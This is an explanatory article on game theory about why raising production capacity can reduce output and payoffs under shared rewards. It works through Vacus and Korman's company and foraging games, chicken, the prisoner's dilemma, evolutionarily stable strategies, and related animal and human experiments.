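# Free-riding under productivity-based rewards: why raising individual production capacity can reduce group output and individual payoffs

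## What is the puzzle, and what does a reader need to know first?

Free-riding means benefiting from what others produce while leaving most or all of the work to them. It can arise wherever people share what they produce, including in firms that use productivity-based rewards, meaning pay that depends on workers' output rather than their hours. Such pay may depend partly on a worker's own output and partly on that of colleagues, as when a salesperson earns a personal commission plus a share of a team bonus. Under some conditions, when the members of a team paid this way become more capable, they shirk so much more that total output falls and each of them ends up worse off. This is puzzling because one would expect greater ability to benefit the team, and in the simplest models it does.

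The computer scientists Robin Vacus and Amos Korman proved this for a simple game of workers in a company. They released a preprint in July 2023, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the final version on 26 March 2024 as *Abundant resources can trigger reduced consumption*. The paper is mainly about animals that search for food in groups, where more food can leave every animal eating less. The company game is a second illustration. For workers, Vacus and Korman claim only that the effect can occur "under certain reward mechanisms", and they did not measure it in any firm.

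### Two colleagues with better tools

Suppose Marta and Owen work at the same firm, and each decides whether to make an effort. This example is a simplified variant of Vacus and Korman's game, with invented numbers and no element of luck. A worker makes 10 units a week with effort and 5 without. The firm pays each of them the average of the two outputs. Making an effort is as unpleasant as losing 2 units of pay. To both of them, pay is worth its face value up to 10 units, and anything beyond that adds nothing.

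At first both work. The pair makes 20 units and each earns 10, or 8 after subtracting the cost of effort. Neither has a reason to slack off. If Marta did, her output would drop by 5 and her pay by 2.5, more than the 2 she would save in effort.

Then the firm buys better tools. A worker who makes an effort now produces 12 units, and one who doesn't produces 6. If both keep working, they produce 24 units and are paid 12 each. If Marta shirks while Owen works, her pay falls to 9. She has no use for anything above 10, so she loses only 1, and she saves 2 by avoiding the effort. She is therefore better off shirking as long as Owen works, and the same is true for Owen. But if both shirk, each has a reason to start working again, because effort would raise their pay from 6 to 9, a gain of 3, which exceeds the 2 they save by shirking.

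For reasons explained below, the two naturally settle into each working half the time. With tools that are 20% better, the pair then produces an average of 18 units instead of 20, a 10% drop, and each one's average payoff falls from 8 to 7.5.

Four quantities move in this story, and everyday talk of "productivity" tends to run them together:

- *Production capacity* is how much a worker who makes an effort can produce. It rose from 10 to 12. A shirker's output rose with it, from 5 to 6.
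- *Effort* is what each worker chooses. Someone who makes the effort is a producer, and someone who saves the cost is a shirker.
- *Output* is what the two actually make, and it depends on capacity and effort together.
- *Payoff* is what a worker's pay is worth to that worker, minus the cost of any effort.

Payoff is different from pay. With the new tools and both at work, each would earn 12 but still have a payoff of 8. Output can also change without changing the average payoff. If Owen always shirked and Marta always worked, output would be 18 and their payoffs would be 9 and 7, which average to the same 8 they had when the pair made 20. Vacus and Korman use "reverse correlation" to mean that workers' eventual payoff falls as capacity rises. Total output often falls too, but the term refers only to payoff.

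### Sharing the fruits of effort

Economists use the term "team production" when several people contribute effort to a result and share its value. Many use it only when nobody can tell how much of the result each person produced, as when two people lift a crate that neither could lift alone. Marta and Owen are a team in a looser sense. The firm can see exactly what each of them produces, but its pay rule makes them a team.

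Sharing creates a temptation to free-ride. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025), Garrett Cullity gives three conditions for this temptation: what each member gets depends mainly on what the others contribute, a member is likely to lose more than they gain by contributing, and one person's choice has little influence on anyone else's. Each member may then prefer to leave the work to the rest, and if many do, everyone can end up worse off than if all had contributed. Cullity traces interest in such incentives to Plato and finds the problem's structure implicit in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). David Hume made it explicit in 1739–40, observing that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand people cannot.

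Hume's remark links free-riding to large groups, which do make it worse, but it can also occur in a team of two. Cullity's second condition is the one that matters for Marta, and the new tools changed whether she meets it. With the old tools, she gained 2.5 from her effort and gave up 2 to make it. With the new ones, if Owen is working, she gains 1 and still gives up 2.

### Best responses and equilibrium

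Game theory makes this kind of reasoning exact. A game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a payoff for each player under every combination of choices. The table shows Marta's payoffs with the old tools and the new. Owen's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Owen produces | Owen shirks |
|---|---|---|
| **Marta produces** | *R*: 8 before, 8 after | *S*: 5.5 before, 7 after |
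| **Marta shirks** | *T*: 7.5 before, 9 after | *P*: 5 before, 6 after |

The letters are conventional, and Steven Kuhn explains them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). *R* is the reward when both players cooperate, *S* is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone, *T* is the "temptation" payoff for being the only one who doesn't cooperate, and *P* is the punishment when neither does.

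Marta's *best response* to a given choice of Owen's is the choice that earns her the most. We can find it by comparing the two numbers in a column. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which everyone is playing a best response. No one can gain by changing only their own choice, though the outcome may still be bad for the players.

Three patterns cover most of what can happen in a game like this one.

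**Producing is best whatever the other does.** This requires *R* > *T* and *S* > *P*. The old tools met both conditions, since 8 is greater than 7.5 in the left-hand column and 5.5 is greater than 5 in the right. Producing is then what game theorists call a dominant choice, so the only equilibrium is for both to produce.

In **Chicken**, *T* > *R* > *S* > *P*, and each player wants to do the opposite of the other. The name comes from the dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. The new tools put Marta and Owen in this game, with payoffs of 9, 8, 7 and 6. If Owen works, Marta would rather shirk and get 9 than work and get 8. If he shirks, she would rather work and get 7 than let output fall further and get 6.

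In the **prisoner's dilemma**, the last two payoffs change places, so that *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. Each person now does best by shirking, whatever the other does, but both do better if both produce than if both shirk. Marta and Owen would have faced this dilemma with their old tools if effort had reduced the producer's payoff by 3 instead of 2. The payoffs would have been *T* = 7.5, *R* = 7, *P* = 5 and *S* = 4.5. Both would have shirked and received 5 each, when they could have had 7 each by producing. According to Kuhn's history of the game, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues at the Rand Corporation play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners who are each offered a deal for confessing.

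Chicken's role in the workers' story is a little surprising, because people often treat the prisoner's dilemma as the model of all free-riding. Cullity's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives chicken as an example of a conflict that is *not* a free-rider problem, since it isn't about producing a shared good efficiently. Vacus and Korman do use the term for a game with chicken's payoffs, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Cullity treats a free-rider problem as a real-world difficulty, not an abstract ranking of payoffs, and allows for cases in which people would contribute if few others did. Unlike two drivers on a collision course, Marta and Owen are producing something, and the incentive to leave the work to the other holds down their output.

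### Which equilibrium?

Chicken has more than one equilibrium. In two of them, one colleague always works and the other always shirks. The third involves a *mixed strategy*, in which a player assigns a probability to each choice instead of settling on one. Let *p* be the probability that Owen produces. Marta's expected payoff is 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*) if she works and 9*p* + 6(1 − *p*) if she shirks. The two are equal when *p* is one half, and both then come to 7.5. At that point Marta has nothing to gain from favouring either choice, and if she too works half the time, the same goes for Owen. In general the probability of producing in this equilibrium of chicken is

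*p*\* = (*S* − *P*) / [(*S* − *P*) + (*T* − *R*)].

The numerator is what a worker gains by producing when the other shirks. The added term in the denominator is what a worker gains by shirking when the other produces. As the gain from shirking grows relative to the gain from producing, workers produce less.

In a large workforce whose members meet in random pairs, *p*\* can also be the share of people who work hard, so no one has to choose at random.

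Indifference might seem a flimsy basis for stability, since at *p*\* a worker loses nothing by behaving differently. The idea that answers this worry comes from biology. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the *evolutionarily stable strategy*, or ESS, to a wide readership in 1973, and Maynard Smith, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* record, gave Price the credit for the idea. Write π(*x* | *y*) for the payoff of playing *x* against someone who plays *y*. A strategy σ is an ESS if, for every other strategy μ, one of two things holds:

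- π(σ | σ) > π(μ | σ), so that anyone who deviates does worse at once; or
- π(σ | σ) = π(μ | σ) and π(σ | μ) > π(μ | μ), so that deviating costs nothing at first, but σ does better against the deviants than they do against each other.

Working half the time passes the second test. If workers drifted to producing 60% of the time, shirking would earn 7.8 and working 7.6, which would push people back towards shirking. At 40%, working would earn 7.4 and shirking 7.2, which would push them back towards working. The best-known example in biology is the Hawk–Dove game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) sets out in full. Animals contest a resource worth *V*, and losing a fight lowers an animal's payoff by *C*. When *C* exceeds *V*, the payoffs have the same order as those of chicken, and the ESS is to fight with probability *V*/*C*.

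Some games, such as rock–paper–scissors, have no ESS. Vacus and Korman therefore made sure that each game they compared had exactly one, except at isolated borderline values of capacity, so that there was a definite outcome to compare before and after capacity increased.

Both workers lose under the ESS, but not under every equilibrium. An ESS is a strategy that everyone shares, which suits a population of interchangeable workers who have no way to agree on who does what. Two colleagues who know each other might instead settle into fixed roles. If Marta becomes the one who works, the pair still makes only 18 units, less than with the old tools. But Owen's payoff is then 9, which is more than he got with the old tools, and only Marta, who gets 7, is worse off.

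### Why this is not a contradiction

In every cell of the table, the payoff with the new tools is at least as high as with the old. In the version of the game for which Vacus and Korman gave a proof, all four payoffs rise strictly with capacity. Better tools can therefore leave workers worse off only by changing how people behave.

The change can be split into two steps. If both keep working after they get the tools, output rises from 20 to 24 and payoffs stay at 8. When the two then adjust, they shirk more, and output falls to 18 and payoffs to 7.5. The extra shirking reduces output by 6 units, which is more than the 4 units the tools added.

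Better tools can't leave a person working alone worse off in this way, because that person can always carry on as before. Marta can carry on as before too, but she can't make Owen do so, and part of her pay depends on him. When he stops working, her payoff drops from 8 to 7 if she works and from 9 to 6 if she doesn't. Each ignores the loss they cause the other when deciding whether to work.

The prisoner's dilemma shows that sensible individual choices can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another available one. Vacus and Korman's result instead compares two equilibria, one before an improvement and one after it. A team that wastes half of its potential output both before and after getting better tools can still gain from them. For the team to end up worse off, it has to lose more from the extra shirking than it gains from the tools.

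## Is the cause shared pay, satiation or both?

Two features of the Company game, Vacus and Korman's model of workers, could each explain why better tools backfire. A worker's pay depends partly on what a colleague produces, and pay is subject to satiation, meaning that each extra unit is worth less to the worker than the one before. Removing one feature at a time shows what each contributes.

Vacus and Korman (2023) describe the model in *Enhanced Food Availability can Deteriorate Fitness through Excessive Scrounging*, the preprint of their PNAS paper. In the two-worker version, a producer bears an effort cost *c* and has probability *h* of making something worth γ, the production capacity, and otherwise makes nothing. A shirker bears no effort cost and has the same probability of making something worth *a*γ, where *a* is a fraction below one. Each worker's pay is *s* times their own output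 plus 1 − *s* times their colleague's, where *s* is the own-output weight, and a function φ converts that pay into utility, or what the pay is worth to the worker. Their proof uses φ(*x*) = 1 − *e*⁻²ˣ, which rises quickly at low pay and flattens out as it approaches 1.

### Sharing without satiation

Suppose that pay never loses its value, so that φ(*x*) = *x*. Effort raises a worker's expected output from *ha*γ to *h*γ, and the worker's pay rises by a fraction *s* of the increase. Effort is worthwhile when

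*sh*(1 − *a*)γ > *c*.

Nothing in this condition depends on the colleague. A hard-working colleague adds to the worker's pay, but when every unit of pay is worth the same, being richer doesn't weaken the motive to earn more. Both workers therefore change their minds at the same capacity,

γ₀ = *c* / [*hs*(1 − *a*)].

When capacity γ is below γ₀, shirking is dominant and each worker's payoff is *ha*γ. Above γ₀, producing is dominant and the payoff is *h*γ − *c*. Both payoffs rise with capacity, and so does output.

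At the switch, the only remaining point where the payoff could fall, it jumps up by *c*(1 − *s*)/*s*. A worker at γ₀ is indifferent about making an effort, so their own switch doesn't change their payoff, and the whole jump comes from their colleague's. In the case that Vacus and Korman simulated, with *h* = *a* = ½, *s* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.25, the switch comes at a capacity of about 1.43. Each worker's payoff rises there from 0.36 to 0.46, and the pair's expected output doubles from 0.71 to 1.43.

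Ordinary free-riding occurs in this game when capacity lies between *s*γ₀ and γ₀ (1.00 to 1.43 in the simulated case), where the workers are in a prisoner's dilemma. Raising capacity further gets them out of it, because a worker's gain from effort keeps growing while the cost stays the same. Vacus and Korman proved the result for two workers. The reasoning carries over to larger teams under the same pay rule, since one person's effort still adds *sh*(1 − *a*)γ to that person's pay whatever the others do.

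### Satiation without sharing

With satiation restored and sharing removed (*s* = 1), each worker is paid only for their own output. A worker's payoff is then the larger of *h*φ(γ) − *c* from producing and *h*φ(*a*γ) from shirking (φ(0) is zero here, so a failed attempt adds nothing). Both amounts rise with capacity, so payoffs can't fall.

Output can fall as capacity rises. With the exponential utility function, *h* = *a* = ½ and *c* = 0.07, effort is worth ½(*e*⁻ᵞ − *e*⁻²ᵞ) to the worker. This value is tiny when capacity is tiny, because there is little to gain. It passes 0.07 near a capacity of 0.18, where the worker starts making an effort, and peaks at 0.125 when capacity is about 0.69. It drops below 0.07 again near 1.78, where the worker stops making an effort because they have enough without it.

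If two such workers are each paid only for their own output, their combined output falls from 1.78 to 0.89 at that point. Their payoffs stay at 0.416, because each stops at the capacity where working and stopping give the same payoff. Neither goes back to work at higher capacities, so output doesn't return to 1.78 until capacity has doubled to 3.56.

Satiation alone is therefore enough to explain the fall in output but not the fall in payoffs. For payoffs to fall, one worker's shirking has to hurt another, which happens when pay is shared. The same side effect raised payoffs in the linear game, where greater capacity made people start working and each gained from the colleague's switch. With satiation, greater capacity makes people stop working, so each loses from the colleague's switch instead. Not much sharing is needed. Vacus and Korman proved that, with *h* = *a* = ½ and the exponential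 function, for every *s* below one there is some effort cost and some range of capacities for which the equilibrium payoff falls as capacity rises.

### How much satiation does it take?

Almost everyone values the thousandth unit of pay less than the first, so it matters how fast the value has to drop before a worker gives up. The calculation is easiest for a lone worker whose output is certain. Effort is then worth

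*G*(γ) = φ(γ) − φ(*a*γ).

Writing φ′ for the value of one more unit of pay, the slope of *G* is φ′(γ) − *a*φ′(*a*γ). Multiplying by γ gives

γ*G*′(γ) = γφ′(γ) − *a*γφ′(*a*γ).

The right-hand side contains *x*φ′(*x*) evaluated at the producer's pay γ and at the shirker's pay *a*γ. This expression is proportional to the value of a one per cent raise to someone who earns *x*. Higher capacity raises the worker's pay by the same percentage with or without effort. The raise is larger in absolute terms for a producer, but a producer also earns more to begin with. If the raise is worth more to the worker as a shirker than as a producer, effort becomes less attractive as capacity grows.

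This is bound to happen if *x*φ′(*x*) is falling over the whole range between the two levels of pay. Its slope is

φ′(*x*) + *x*φ″(*x*) = φ′(*x*)[1 − *r*(*x*)], where *r*(*x*) = −*x*φ″(*x*)/φ′(*x*).

Economists call *r* relative risk aversion because the same curvature determines how much a person dislikes gambling a given percentage of what they have. A one per cent raise is worth less at higher pay if and only if *r* exceeds one. The table shows how this affects the value of effort when a shirker makes half as much as a producer.

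| Utility of pay | Relative risk aversion | Value of effort at γ = 1 | Value of effort at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √*x* | ½ | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| ln *x* | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 − *e*⁻²ˣ | 2*x* | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Logarithmic utility is the boundary between better tools encouraging effort and discouraging it. Doubling someone's pay is then worth the same at any level, so effort that doubles output is always worth ln 2, and better tools don't affect the decision. With the exponential function, relative risk aversion grows with pay and passes one, its value under logarithmic utility, when pay is ½. This is why the lone worker first starts working and later stops as tools improve. Without sharing, adding luck changes little, because a success probability *h* only multiplies the value of effort by *h* and leaves its peak in the same place.

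Labour economists use the same condition to study working hours. A higher wage makes an hour of work more rewarding (the substitution effect), but it also makes the worker richer and so less in need of the money (the income effect). In the model in *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* (Chetty, 2006), a one per cent wage rise increases the benefit of an extra hour by one per cent through the substitution effect and reduces it by *r* per cent through the income effect, so people work more after a raise exactly when *r* is below one. This assumes that they have no other income and that working more doesn't change how much they enjoy what they buy. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2016) expresses the same boundary in terms of productivity. If productivity doubles, people choose to work less only if the value of an extra unit of consumption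 more than halves. Actual workers seem to be close to this boundary. Chetty's average estimates of *r* are between 0.71 and 0.97, while the long decline in working hours that Boppart and Krusell describe points to a value slightly above one.

The comparison with working hours also shows that the Company game assumes effort is all or nothing. The lone worker's output falls only because of this assumption. Suppose instead that output is capacity times effort, and that workers can choose any amount of effort, with each additional bit harder than the last. Choosing how much effort to make is then the same as choosing how much to produce. Better tools reduce the effort needed for each additional unit of output, so the worker chooses to produce more. Someone with *r* above one would work less after getting better tools, but not so much less that output fell.

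The shirker's fraction, *a*, also matters. If a lone worker makes nothing without effort, *a* is zero and effort is worth φ(γ) − φ(0), which never shrinks as capacity grows. Better tools can therefore make idleness more attractive to a lone worker only if they produce something while the worker is idle. In a team, a colleague's output can have the same effect even when *a* is zero. Suppose Marta and Owen, who have no use for pay above 10, produce nothing if they shirk. With a capacity of 10, both still work, for a payoff of 8 each. With a capacity of 18, half of what one of them makes is worth 9 to the other, who can get it without working. They are then in a game of chicken in which each works seven-eighths of the time, for an average payoff of 7.875. Average output meanwhile rises from 20 to 31.5. Either payoffs or output can therefore fall without the other falling.

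### When a producer depends on nobody

Vacus and Korman proved that no game of producers and shirkers can show reverse correlation if a producer's payoff doesn't depend on what the others do, even if a shirker's payoff does. The finding that payoffs can't fall without sharing is a special case of this result.

The proof assumes that higher capacity never lowers anyone's payoff when everyone's behaviour is held fixed, and that nobody is worse off when colleagues produce more often and capacity is held fixed. A producer's payoff is *A*(γ), and a shirker's payoff is *B*(*p*, γ) when each colleague produces with probability *p*. If anyone produces in equilibrium, the equilibrium payoff is *A*(γ), and shirking can't give a higher payoff. If everyone shirks, the equilibrium payoff is *B*(0, γ), and producing can't give a higher payoff. When capacity rises from γ₁ to γ₂, there are four possible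 cases, depending on whether anyone produces at each capacity.

- Some people produce both before and after. The payoff goes from *A*(γ₁) to *A*(γ₂), which is at least as high because capacity has risen.
- Nobody produces before or after. The payoff goes from *B*(0, γ₁) to *B*(0, γ₂), which is at least as high for the same reason.
- Some people produce before and nobody does after. The old payoff *A*(γ₁) is no more than *A*(γ₂), which is what a producer could still get after the change. Since everyone has chosen to shirk instead, shirking must pay at least that much.
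- Nobody produces before, and after the change people produce with probability *p*₂. The old payoff *B*(0, γ₁) is no more than *B*(*p*₂, γ₁), because productive colleagues do no harm. That in turn is no more than *B*(*p*₂, γ₂), because capacity has risen, and this is no more than *A*(γ₂), the new payoff.

The third case is harmless even though the whole team has stopped working, because colleagues can't reduce what a person gets from producing. Anyone who finds the new situation worse than the old can go back to work and get at least what they had before. Shared pay removes that fallback, as it did for Marta when Owen stopped working.

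Small changes to the rules can decide whether picking is a safe fallback, with a payoff that doesn't depend on what the other animals do. In Vacus and Korman's game about animals picking fruit, a picker eats part of what it picks and shares the rest, which falls to the ground, with all the scroungers, the animal equivalent of shirkers. Its meal therefore depends on how many scroungers there are. If only the scroungers eat the fallen fruit, a picker always gets the same fraction of what it picks, and reverse correlation is impossible.

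Reverse correlation requires producers who depend on others, but that dependence isn't sufficient. In the linear game, a producer loses *h*γ(1 − *s*)(1 − *a*) when the colleague shirks, which is more than zero whenever pay is shared. Payoffs still only rise as capacity increases, because higher capacity never gives a worker a reason to shirk.

### Does it depend on which equilibrium the workers reach?

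When the workers are in a game of chicken, Vacus and Korman measure payoffs at the mixed equilibrium. One could object that payoffs then fall only because of poor coordination, since workers who act independently sometimes shirk at the same time. Two workers with fixed roles would avoid this.

Standard theory can't predict which equilibrium will occur. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, point out that all three equilibria of chicken pass the usual tests for ruling out implausible ones. Models of how people adjust over time do predict an outcome, which depends on whether the players have distinct roles.

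Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this with students who played the Hawk–Dove game, which has the same structure as chicken. Eight groups, all but one with 12 members, played for two minutes at a time and could switch between hawk and dove at any time. In the mixed equilibrium, two-thirds play hawk. When every student played against all the others, the share of hawks reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. In other rounds, the experimenters split the same students into two halves that played only against each other, without telling them which arrangement was in force. One half drifted towards hawk and the other towards dove. At the end of a round, the share of hawks differed between the halves by 60 percentage points, compared with 23 when everyone played everyone. The halves separated even though full separation would have paid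 one half five times as much as the other.

Interchangeable workers who are teamed up at random resemble the undivided group, so the mixed equilibrium is a sensible prediction for them. A salesperson who always works with a technician is closer to the divided group, but even there a clear division of labour isn't assured. In the experiment the separation was incomplete, and the students could see exactly how everyone they faced was behaving. People at work often know only a few cases. Arigapudi and colleagues modelled players who judge by a sample of what others have done, and found that the mixed outcome could be stable between two separate populations, provided some players used small samples and others large ones. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2023), which replaced the earlier paper, reports that such mixing often persists in coordination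 games, but not when all players use samples of the same size.

So the objection has some force for colleagues with fixed roles. The table shows what happens to them in the Company game with exponential utility, *h* = *a* = ½, *c* = 0.07 and *s* = 0.6. Both workers produce up to a capacity of about 1.78. The lone worker stopped at almost the same capacity, but this is a coincidence. Above 1.78, one worker shirks while the other keeps producing, and above about 2.18 neither produces.

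| Production capacity | Who works | Producer's payoff | Shirker's payoff | Average payoff | Pair's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 1.78 | Both | 0.583 | – | 0.583 | 1.78 |
| Just above 1.78 | One | 0.513 | 0.583 | 0.548 | 1.33 |
| Just below 2.18 | One | 0.549 | 0.627 | 0.588 | 1.63 |
| Just above 2.18 | Neither | – | 0.549 | 0.549 | 1.09 |

With coordination, the fall still happens, but as two sudden drops instead of the gradual decline that occurs in the mixed equilibrium. The drop at 1.78 occurs because the worker who stops there is indifferent between working and shirking, and so loses nothing, while the one who carries on loses the benefit of a productive colleague. The average falls in this way whenever shirking hurts the other person. The same thing happens to Marta and Owen in the original version of their story, where a shirker makes half as much as a producer. With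 fixed roles, their average payoff drops from 8 to 7 at a capacity of about 10.7 and climbs back to 8 at 12.

When capacity is between 1.78 and 2.18, only the worker who produces is worse off, as Marta was when she took on the fixed role of the one who works. Above 2.18, shirking is each worker's best choice whatever the other does, so the game has only one equilibrium and both workers get the same payoff. There is also only one equilibrium just below 1.78, where producing is the best choice whatever the other does. We can therefore compare these two equilibria without assuming anything about how workers coordinate. Each worker's payoff is 0.583 just below 1.78 and 0.549 just above 2.18, and it stays below 0.583 until capacity reaches about 2.5.

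Marta and Owen's example does not pass this stricter test. They value extra pay fully up to 10 and not at all above it, so shirking becomes dominant only at a capacity of 16. At that capacity, each gets 8 without any effort, as much as they had with the old tools. The two of them can end up worse off together only if they miscoordinate.

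## Can it happen when nobody ever has enough?

In the Company game, better tools can lower payoffs only if extra pay loses value as workers earn more. This condition comes from the firm's pay rule. Under other sharing rules, payoffs can fall even when each additional unit is worth as much as the last. The clearest example is Vacus and Korman's fruit-picking game, in which animals want to eat as much as they can.

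### The foraging game

A producer picks 1 unit of high-hanging fruit and γ units of low-hanging fruit, for a total of 1 + γ. A scrounger picks only the γ units of low-hanging fruit and watches the ground for what others drop. Every animal immediately eats a fraction *s* of what it finds and drops the rest. The finder and all the scroungers then split the fallen fruit equally. An animal's payoff is the amount it eats. Production capacity rises when low-hanging fruit becomes more abundant.

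Biologists call *s* the finder's share. It resembles the own-output weight in the Company game, except that a worker there gets the same cut of a colleague's output with or without making an effort, while in the foraging game only scroungers get a cut of what others find.

When there is no low-hanging fruit (γ = 0), the game has the same payoffs as the producer–scrounger model that William Vickery, Luc-Alain Giraldeau and colleagues published in 1991. Uribe, Ávila-Chauvet and Mejía (2026), in *Personality Traits and Producer Behavior*, give that model's prediction for the proportion of producers in a group as

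*P* = *a*/*F* + 1/*G*.

Here *F* is the amount of food in a patch, *a* is the amount the finder eats before others arrive, and *G* is the size of the group. The ratio *a*/*F* is the finder's share, so a group of ten whose finders keep 30% should contain 40% producers. The formula gives the mix at which producers and scroungers eat equally well. It ignores that an animal that switches roles changes the number of producers and scroungers, which matters in groups as small as those Vacus and Korman analysed.

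### Two animals

An animal that produces instead of scrounging gains 1 unit of high-hanging fruit. What it gives up depends on its companion. If the companion scrounges, it takes half of the fruit that the producer drops, or (1 − *s*)(1 + γ)/2. If the companion produces, the animal forgoes its half of the fruit that the companion drops, which is the same amount. Producing is therefore better, whatever the companion does, as long as this amount is less than 1. That is true up to a capacity of

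γₛ = (1 + *s*)/(1 − *s*).

When γ is below γₛ, both animals produce and eat 1 + γ each, but above it both scrounge and eat only γ each. If finders eat a fifth of their fruit on the spot, γₛ is 1.5. Each animal's meal drops from 2.5 to 1.5 at that point and doesn't return to 2.5 until γ reaches 2.5.

Above γₛ the animals are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would eat more if both produced. Greater capacity leads them into this dilemma, whereas it led the workers out of one in the Company game without satiation.

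Vacus and Korman's Theorem 2 covers groups of two and three animals. With two, there is exactly one ESS at every capacity except γₛ. Payoffs rise with capacity both below and above γₛ, but drop as capacity passes it. With three, there is exactly one ESS at every capacity, and if *s* is below ½, payoffs fall steadily as capacity rises over some range.

### Three animals

With three animals, how much each one loses by producing depends on what the others do. Each producer drops an amount of fruit *d* = (1 − *s*)(1 + γ).

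- If both companions produce, a lone scrounger would get half of what each of them drops. An animal that produces forgoes this, so producing costs it *d*.
- If one companion produces and the other scrounges, a producer loses half of its own fallen fruit to the scrounger. It also forgoes a third of what the other producer drops. The total cost is 5*d*/6.
- If both companions scrounge, they take two-thirds of what the producer drops, so the cost is 2*d*/3.

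Fruit that scroungers drop only changes hands among the scroungers and cancels out. If each companion produces with probability *p*, the average cost of producing is *d*(2 + *p*)/3. The benefit is still 1 unit of high-hanging fruit. Setting the two equal gives

*p*\* = 3/[(1 − *s*)(1 + γ)] − 2

whenever this lies between 0 and 1. The equilibrium is stable because the cost of producing goes up with *p*, so if too many animals produce, scrounging becomes the better choice. With two animals the cost is the same whatever the companion does, which is why both switch at once.

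The animals eat everything they find. Each finds γ, plus 1 more when it produces, so the average payoff is γ + *p*\*. The table gives the results when *s* = 0.2.

| Low-hanging fruit, γ | Probability of producing, *p*\* | Food per animal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.875 | 0 | 0.875 |
| 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 |

As γ rises from 0.25 to 0.875, the low-hanging fruit more than triples, but each animal eats 30% less. At 0.875, the animals eat less than they would if there were no low-hanging fruit. Their intake can't fall that low once γ passes 1, because an animal that eats only low-hanging fruit then gets more than 1.

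The formula also shows that the condition in the theorem is stricter than it needs to be. The slope of γ + *p*\* is

1 − 3/[(1 − *s*)(1 + γ)²],

which is lowest at the capacity where the first scrounging appears. There 1 + γ equals 1/(1 − *s*), and the slope is 3*s* − 2. Food per animal therefore falls for every finder's share below two-thirds. Vacus and Korman's proof gives one-half because it compares only the two ends of the range in which producing and scrounging coexist. When *s* is between one-half and two-thirds, food per animal dips and then recovers before the range ends. These dips are small. With *s* = 0.6, food per animal goes from 2.50 to 2.48.

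For four animals, Vacus and Korman used simulations, which showed food per animal falling over a wide range of capacities for each of the three finder's shares they plotted. The same reasoning as before gives *p*\* = √(4/*d* − 2) − 1, and food per animal falls for every *s* below five-ninths. With *s* = 0.2, it drops 11%, from 0.73 when there is no low-hanging fruit to a low of 0.65 when γ is about 0.43.

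### Why more fruit favours scrounging

In the Company game, better tools discourage effort because satiation shrinks what a worker gains by producing. In the foraging game, the gain from producing stays at 1 while the disadvantage of producing grows. Extra low-hanging fruit doesn't increase a producer's advantage in finding food, since a scrounger finds it too. But it increases the amount that each producer drops, so scroungers take more from a producer, and a producer forgoes more by not scrounging.

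This takes two features that the Company game lacks. One is that capacity adds the same amount to everybody's output instead of multiplying it. If high-hanging fruit became more abundant in the same proportion as low-hanging fruit, what an animal gains by producing and what it gives up to produce would also grow in that proportion. No animal would have a reason to change its behaviour, and all would eat more.

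The other is that an animal that produces gets none of the fruit that others drop. If all the animals split the fallen fruit equally, a producer would keep part of its high-hanging fruit and still get its full share of the fallen fruit, so every animal would always produce. The Company game's pay rule works this way. Even tools that added a fixed amount to everyone's output wouldn't make a worker who is never satiated shirk, since the worker's gain from effort wouldn't change. A firm would get the animals' result only if people who did less of their own work got more of the credit for their colleagues' work, perhaps because they had time to attach themselves to other people's projects.

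The effect disappears if only scroungers eat the fallen fruit, because a producer's payoff then doesn't depend on what others do. The preprint gives that payoff as 1 + γ, although the rule it describes implies *s*(1 + γ). The conclusion holds either way, because neither amount depends on the number of scroungers.

The animals are no better off under this rule. With *s* = 0.2, a producer now eats 0.2(1 + γ), and in equilibrium each animal gets the larger of that amount and γ. At γ = 0.25, each gets 0.25, compared with 1.25 under the original rule. If a team's payoffs never fall as capacity grows, that may be because almost everyone was already free-riding.

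### Do animals behave like this?

The theory assumes that animals reach the equilibrium, and some birds do. In Mottley and Giraldeau (2000), *Experimental evidence that group foragers can converge on predicted producer–scrounger equilibria*, three captive flocks of spice finches could alternate between producing and scrounging, and they converged on the predicted level of scrounging after five to eight days.

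The experiment also produced a result less favourable to Vacus and Korman's effect. As scrounging became more common, the scroungers' feeding rate fell sharply, but the producers' fell only slightly or not at all. More food can't reduce payoffs when a producer's intake doesn't depend on the others, and these flocks were close to that case.

Wild birds also adjust how much they scrounge. Carib grackles in Barbados soften dry food by dunking it in water, and other grackles steal the dunked pieces. Morand-Ferron, Giraldeau and Lefebvre (2007), in *Wild Carib grackles play a producer–scrounger game*, put dog food near a puddle and made each tactic harder in turn. A fence between the food and the water lengthened the producers' trip from 2.4 to 6.6 seconds, and the proportion of scroungers rose. It fell again when the researchers reopened the gap in the fence. Replacing a round puddle with a long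 one spread the birds out and cut the success rate of thefts from 48% to 37%. Scrounging then appeared to decline, though not quite significantly, and it rose significantly when the round puddle returned. Producers took 104 seconds on average to get a meal and scroungers took 130, but the times varied so much that the difference wasn't significant. This fits an equilibrium in which both tactics are equally rewarding, but it isn't strong evidence for one.

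People responded less in the experiment by Uribe and colleagues, in which groups of four searched for food in a virtual landscape. When each search took eight seconds instead of almost no time, the median number of searches in four minutes dropped from 18 to 3. But the players still did far more producing than scrounging. On a scale from −1 (pure scrounging) to 1 (pure producing), the median fell from 0.92 to 0.83.

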